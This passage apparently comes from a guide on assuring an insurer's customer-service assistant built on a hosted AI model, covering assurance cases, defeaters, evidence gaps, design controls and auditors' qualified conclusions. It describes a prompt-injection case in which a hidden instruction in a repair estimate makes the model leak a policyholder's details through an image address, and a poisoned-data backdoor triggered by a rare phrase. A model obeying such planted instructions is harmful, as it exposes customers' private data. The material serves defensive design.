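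People still have to choose the requirements, justify the thresholds and decide which risks to accept. Under ETSI's method, stakeholders approve the measurement plan at the start and again after significant changes, and regularly review the reports. Due diligence on suppliers also remains manual.

Automation also creates work. If the insurer runs 20 independent checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18% of days. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week soon learn to close alarms without investigating. The insurer should start with about five measurements that are easy to collect and hard to misread, including patching deadlines, the comparison of its logs with the reseller's usage report, and a check that every model name in the log has a signed test report. It can add others once the team has shown that it follows up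 the existing alarms.

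## Recording the gaps and deciding whether to rely on the system

By now the insurer has a responsibility table, graded documents, test reports and change records. A board member who wants to know whether one customer can access another's data would have to read all of it and work out which parts matter. An assurance case sets out that reasoning once, as a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states its assumptions. Makers of safety-critical products such as medical devices write these cases, and regulators review them before certification.

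### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has a top claim, which people want to rely on, and sub-claims, which are narrower statements that someone can support directly with evidence. The argument is the reasoning for why the top claim must be true if all the sub-claims are. Assumptions are statements that the case uses without proof.

A defeater is a reason why a step might fail. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the air may be rougher higher up.

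People who write a case want it to succeed, so they tend to overlook its defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter cases, therefore calls for a systematic search for defeaters and a record of the response to each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to part of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Under the method's rules, one unresolved defeater leaves the affected step and every claim above it unsupported. The writers have to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a residual doubt.

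### Can one customer obtain another's data?

The insurer's top claim is that a customer cannot obtain another customer's data through the assistant. In its first argument, the platform team reasons that a customer sees only the assistant's replies, and that someone else's data could get into a reply through the policy lookup, through the document search, through a mix-up between two customers' sessions, or because the model learned it from earlier conversations. The team concludes that if the insurer closes all four routes, no reply can contain another customer's data.

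The argument has a gap, because the top claim can be false even when all four routes are closed. Suppose a builder who is also a customer hides an instruction in a repair estimate, telling the model to add a picture to its reply and put the policyholder's details in the picture's web address. When the policyholder asks about their insurance claim, their browser tries to load the picture from the builder's server, and the builder reads the details in the server's log. All four routes are still closed, because the lookup returned the right customer's data and the reply went to the right customer.

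Someone who didn't write the argument is more likely to notice this. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge, by the team itself, by colleagues who didn't work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One of those involved attributed this partly to the reviewers' mindset, because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

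The insurer closes the hole by having its website show replies as plain text, and adds a fifth sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns only the logged-in customer's policies | Code review, 60 permission tests | The login identifies the right person | A shared account bypasses the check | The insurer's |
| The search returns only documents the customer may see | Access settings, tests with two invented customers | Staff file documents under the right customer | A neighbour's estimate is in the wrong file | The insurer's |
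| Two customers' sessions never mix | 50 pairs of simultaneous test sessions, each with its own code word | Test traffic resembles live traffic | A rare fault appears only under heavy load | The insurer's for its software, the reseller's for the rest |
| Nobody trains a model on customers' conversations | Contract clause, provider's statement | The clause binds both companies | Staff add flagged conversations to a training set | The provider's and the reseller's |
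| Replies load nothing from outside addresses | Website settings, tests with hostile replies | Customers use the insurer's own website | A new mobile app displays pictures | The insurer's |

None of these sub-claims depends on the model resisting prompt injection, so most of the provider's system card is irrelevant to this claim, although it matters for the quality of the assistant's advice.

The sub-claim about training is the weakest. A contract clause entitles the insurer to compensation if the provider breaks its promise, but the clause isn't evidence that the provider keeps that promise. The dates help a little, because if the insurer sent its first real conversation after the snapshot of 15 September 2026 was finished, that snapshot can't have been trained on the insurer's customer conversations. The next version could have been, so the doubt returns whenever the insurer changes models.

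The case also covers only this assistant. If the insurer builds a second one for brokers, who may look up hundreds of clients, the 60 permission tests don't apply to it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) makes this a general rule, matching each piece of evidence to a particular deployment and transferring none of it to another.

### Five causes of an assurance gap

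An assurance gap is a requirement for which the deployer cannot get enough evidence. The right remedy depends on the cause, so the supplier risk manager should record the cause of each gap.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence does not exist | The provider never recorded which web pages it used for training | Make such records a contract term for the next model version |
| The evidence exists, but the provider withholds it | The provider won't share the results of its security tests | Ask for a letter from an outside firm that has read the full results |
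| The evidence covers another product or period | The SOC 2 report covers the provider's own service, but not the reseller's machines | Get the reseller's report and check that it names the AI service |
| The evidence has expired | The provider loosened a filter a week after the insurer's attack tests | Run the tests again |
| Present methods cannot produce the evidence | No test can show that the model has no backdoor | Redesign the system so that the claim is unnecessary |

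A manager outside the provider can't tell whether a record is being withheld or was never made, and could spend a year negotiating for one that doesn't exist. The simplest way to find out is to ask the provider to state in writing whether the record exists. The provider may confirm this even if it refuses to share the record.

A gap can result from both a delay in sharing test results and a change in the model. If the provider hands over its results after eight months, they may describe a version that the insurer no longer uses. The insurer's draft contract therefore asks for results on each model version.

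### Designing the system to need less evidence

The insurer can often change the assistant so that a claim about the provider or the model no longer matters. Each change creates a new claim to prove, but the insurer can usually prove it with its own records and tests.

| Design change | What the insurer no longer has to show | What it has to show instead |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The model never requests a stranger's policy | The software cannot carry out such a request |
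| Filters the insurer runs | The provider's filter hasn't changed since the last test | Its own filter works, and its version is on record |
| Human approval | The model never proposes a harmful change to a policy | Staff notice and reject harmful proposals |
| Less sensitive data | The provider protects customers' names and health details | The software removes these details before each request |
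| A second provider | The first provider will keep its model available | The second model passes the same tests |

Narrower permissions are usually the best choice because they are the easiest to test. They should cover the document search as well as the lookup. Sotiropoulos advises strictly limiting access to the chatbot's searchable documents and the embeddings made from them.

Filters are weaker because adaptive attackers can get past most of them, although the insurer does know when its own filter changes. A filter should therefore never be the only protection for another customer's data.

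Human approval fails when people stop reading what they approve. Someone who approves 200 policy changes in half an hour spends nine seconds on each. Where human oversight is a control, ETSI requires Developers or System Operators to build, verify and maintain technical measures that support it (5.1.4-3). The insurer can verify the control by mixing 20 false changes with real ones. If staff approve four of the false changes, approval stops about 80% of harmful proposals of that kind, and the insurer should use that figure instead of assuming 100%.

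A second provider's model can also check the first one's answers. Suppose each model gets 5% of questions about cover wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. But the two companies probably trained on many of the same web pages, and ambiguous policy wording can mislead any model. If the second model shares half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong on 2.5% of questions, ten times as many. Using a second provider also exposes customers' questions to another company.

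#### When the insurer can do without the claim

Suppose someone poisoned the model's training data years ago, and a rare phrase makes it request a stranger's policy. The insurer can't show that no such phrase exists. In the assistant's first version, a lookup request contains a policy number that the model chooses, and the orchestration software checks whether the number belongs to the logged-in customer:

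```json
{ "tool": "policy_lookup", "policy_number": "HH-20418" }
```

The check works, but one mistake in it could expose every policy. In the second version, the model can only ask for a lookup:

```json
{ "tool": "policy_lookup" }
```

The software takes the customer's number from the login session and returns that customer's policies. The rare phrase can still trigger a request, but the request has no field for naming another customer. An engineer can read the few lines of code that do this, and an auditor can test them in an afternoon. This claim no longer depends on whether the model has a backdoor, which the insurer still doesn't know.

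Security now depends more on the login. A thief who has a customer's password can use the lookup to see that customer's policies, as they could on the rest of the website. The design also doesn't suit brokers, who have to choose among clients.

#### When no control is available

The insurer has no comparable control over whether the provider trains on customers' conversations. The model can't answer a question without receiving its text, so the text has to go to machines that the insurer doesn't run. The insurer's software can't prevent somebody there from copying it into a training set.

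Replacing names and policy numbers with codes reduces the risk, but the software won't recognise everything that identifies someone. A customer might write, "I'm the only dentist in the village and my surgery flooded while I was in rehab." That sentence contains no name or number, yet anyone in the village would know who wrote it. The insurer could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model itself, since no provider would then receive the text. If it keeps the hosted model, it has to decide whether to accept the provider's assurances without proof.

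### Accept, accept with limits, or refuse

The insurer can apply the same rule to every gap:

1. If the law requires the missing evidence or contract term, refuse.
2. If a tested control makes the claim unnecessary, accept.
3. Otherwise, write down the worst realistic harm if the claim is false, whether the insurer would notice it, and whether anyone could undo it. If specific limits keep that harm within what the chief risk officer may accept, accept with those limits and an expiry date.
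4. If they don't, refuse.

"Refuse" applies to a particular use, and the same provider may be acceptable for another. Suppose the claims department wants the assistant to summarise medical reports. The gap about training is the same as before, but the model would have to read the reports in full, and nobody could undo a disclosure. The insurer should refuse that use even if it lets the same model answer questions about burst pipes.

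For a poorly documented model, the record can also serve as the written justification that provision 5.2.3-2 requires. The standard doesn't prescribe its contents, but it also calls for a risk assessment and mitigating controls, so the record should cover the reason for the choice, the risks and the controls. The insurer can take further fields from Gohar and colleagues, who designed a standard card for recording defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for what a record should contain, and tried the card on two case studies. They haven't yet tested it with users, so there is no evidence that it improves decisions, but the fields are sensible. Here is an invented record for the gap about training.

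| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody trains a model on customers' conversations |
| Who raised the doubt | Supplier risk manager, 3 December 2026, during due diligence |
| Cause of the gap | The provider withholds its training records |
| Evidence held | Contract clause, statement by the provider (grade: asserted) |
| Reason for using the model | Two other providers also refused access. The best open-weight model answered 88% of cover questions correctly, and the pass mark is 95% |
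| Harm if the claim is false | A later model could repeat a customer's details to a stranger. The insurer probably wouldn't notice, and nobody could undo it |
| Limits | Codes replace names, addresses and policy numbers. The assistant has no access to medical or bank records |
| Remaining risk | In a sample of 500 messages, 15 still contained details that could identify someone |
| Decision | Accept with limits. Chief risk officer, 15 December 2026 |
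| Expiry | 15 June 2027, or earlier if the model version or the terms change, or if either company reports a breach |

The limits have to match the gap. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a poorly documented chatbot interface, for which he lists rate limits, input checks and monitoring for unusual behaviour. These help against attackers but would not stop a provider from training on conversations.

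An expiry date only works if something happens when it arrives. If nobody has renewed the decision by 15 June, the platform team should switch the assistant to scripted answers. To renew the decision, the manager should have to ask the provider again and file the reply. After two renewals, the decision should go to the board, because by then the insurer is treating a temporary exception as permanent.

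The insurer also has to share this documentation with its customers in an accessible form (5.2.3-2.2). Sotiropoulos suggests a downloadable summary of the risks and safeguards, with instructions for reporting problems. Few customers will download a document before asking about a burst pipe, so the chat window should also show the main point: "Another company's AI model processes your messages. That company has promised not to train on them, but we cannot check this. Please leave out medical and bank details."

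### Why five good links can make a weak chain

A chief risk officer may want a single figure for the whole case. Suppose the manager trusts each of the five sub-claims at 0.9, meaning a 90% chance that it is true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

For 95% confidence overall, each sub-claim would need about 99%. Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a fragment with seven components and found that each needed about 99.3%. They considered that very hard to achieve, and the fragment was only a small part of a full case.

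These figures are much less reliable than they look. The insurer can measure how often its permission check fails, but nobody has measured how often providers break a promise not to train on conversations, so the 0.9 for that sub-claim is only a judgment that it is probably true.

The sub-claims aren't independent either. The redesigned lookup takes the customer's number from the login session, so a fault that mixed up two sessions could defeat both the lookup and session sub-claims. Without independence, the overall figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if the sub-claims always fail together, and 0.5 if no two ever do, because the five doubts then add up to 0.5. Barrett and colleagues call adding the doubts the "sum of doubts" method and list independence among its assumptions, but the result is a lower bound however the sub-claims are related.

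Multiplying also gives a more thorough case a lower total. If the team splits the sub-claim about sessions into two and trusts each part at 0.9, the total drops to 0.53.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative, counting the defeaters the team has resolved, such as 12 out of 14. This avoids invented probabilities, but it doesn't show how much each defeater matters, and a team could improve its score by adding and resolving easy ones. The chief risk officer would learn more from reading the two unresolved defeaters than from the count.

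The arithmetic is still useful for deciding what to work on. If the manager obtains excellent evidence that raises one sub-claim from 0.9 to 0.99, the total rises from 0.59 to 0.65. If the engineers instead change the design so that the case no longer needs that sub-claim, the total rises to 0.66.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Instead of building its own case, the insurer could hire an outsider to assess the assistant with a ready-made method. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released one in January 2026. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe its four parts:

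- a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- interview questions for each group, from leaders and developers to the people the system affects
- a "maturity matrix" that grades the process and its outcomes separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
- a template for the final report, with recommendations

The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also showed the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

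The interviews uncovered several problems. The firm, which had already withdrawn its tool, had built it largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI. In one of the two projects, the developers hadn't properly consulted the intended users and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost knowledge when staff left. The experts generally found the method comprehensive and easy to learn, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

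Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is early. They ran the pilots themselves, used the first one to develop the maturity matrix, and found the experts partly through their own contacts. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation in either pilot, so they tested only the interview-based half of the method. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

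The method suits the insurer less well than it suits an organisation that trains its own model. One expert thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and three suggested changes for companies that use someone else's model, such as adding a role for "integrators". The rating rules show why. The assessor gives each stage and the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest being "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". If lack of access prevents the assessor from rating even one item, both the stage and the whole system get the lowest rating. Any assistant built on a hosted model would probably get this rating, because outsiders can't examine how the provider collected its data or trained the model. The rating would be accurate, but it wouldn't distinguish a careful insurer from a careless one. The ratings for testing and deployment would be more informative.

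The rules also leave it unclear which overall rating to give when an assessor can't see one stage and finds serious failings in another, because two different ratings apply. An assessor who chose "inadequate access" could hide the failings they found.

### What the auditor writes when evidence is missing

Financial auditors have long dealt with missing evidence, and their rules are more precise. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for assurance on subjects other than past accounts in ISAE 3000 (Revised). The standard is still in use, and IAASB (2026) lists only narrow amendments, on the use of outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

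IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* requires an auditor who lacks evidence that could be material to either qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. The choice depends on whether the possible effects are "pervasive", for example if they extend beyond specific aspects of the subject. Missing evidence alone doesn't justify an adverse conclusion, because the auditor hasn't found the statement to be false. If the auditor can't see some of the evidence and has also found something wrong, the report must describe both.

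Suppose the insurer states that customers can't obtain one another's data through the assistant. The auditor has good evidence for everything except the sub-claim about training, and might write:

> We have qualified our conclusion because the model provider did not let us examine records that would show whether it trains models on customers' conversations, and we found no other way to obtain this evidence. Except for the possible effects of this matter, in our opinion the insurer's statement is fair in all material respects for the period from 1 January to 30 June 2027.

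The word "possible" tells the reader that the auditor doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

Now suppose the insurer states instead that the model provider keeps customers' conversations secure. The provider holds almost all of the evidence, so the gap affects the whole statement:

> **Disclaimer of conclusion.** The model provider did not give us access to its systems or records. We could not obtain enough evidence to form a conclusion on the insurer's statement, and we do not express one.

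An insurer that dislikes these wordings might ask for "limited assurance", in which the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem. The IAASB doesn't accept missing evidence as a reason to switch to this lower level partway through an engagement. The rule is sensible, because an auditor who received no evidence from the provider could still truthfully report finding nothing to suggest a problem.

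The insurer can narrow the subject before the audit begins. An auditor should accept an engagement only if they expect to get the evidence, so a provider's written refusal is a good reason to leave its records out of the scope. The auditor can then give a clean conclusion on the lookup and the document search, but may have to make clear in the report that it covers only part of the original subject.

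XRB, New Zealand's standards board for accounting and auditing, describes the same approach outside AI, in a new standard for sustainability reports. An auditor who can't obtain information from an outside source still has to gather sufficient evidence, and the missing information may lead to a limit on scope and more modified conclusions.

The chief risk officer's signature counts towards the insurer's own due diligence requirement, which allows exceptions that the chief risk officer has approved. It doesn't change the auditor's conclusion on customers' data, because accepting a risk isn't evidence that the risk is small. The auditor could therefore give a clean conclusion on due diligence and a qualified one on customers' data. The insurer should always share the two together, because someone who saw only the first might think that the auditor had checked what the provider does with the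 conversations.
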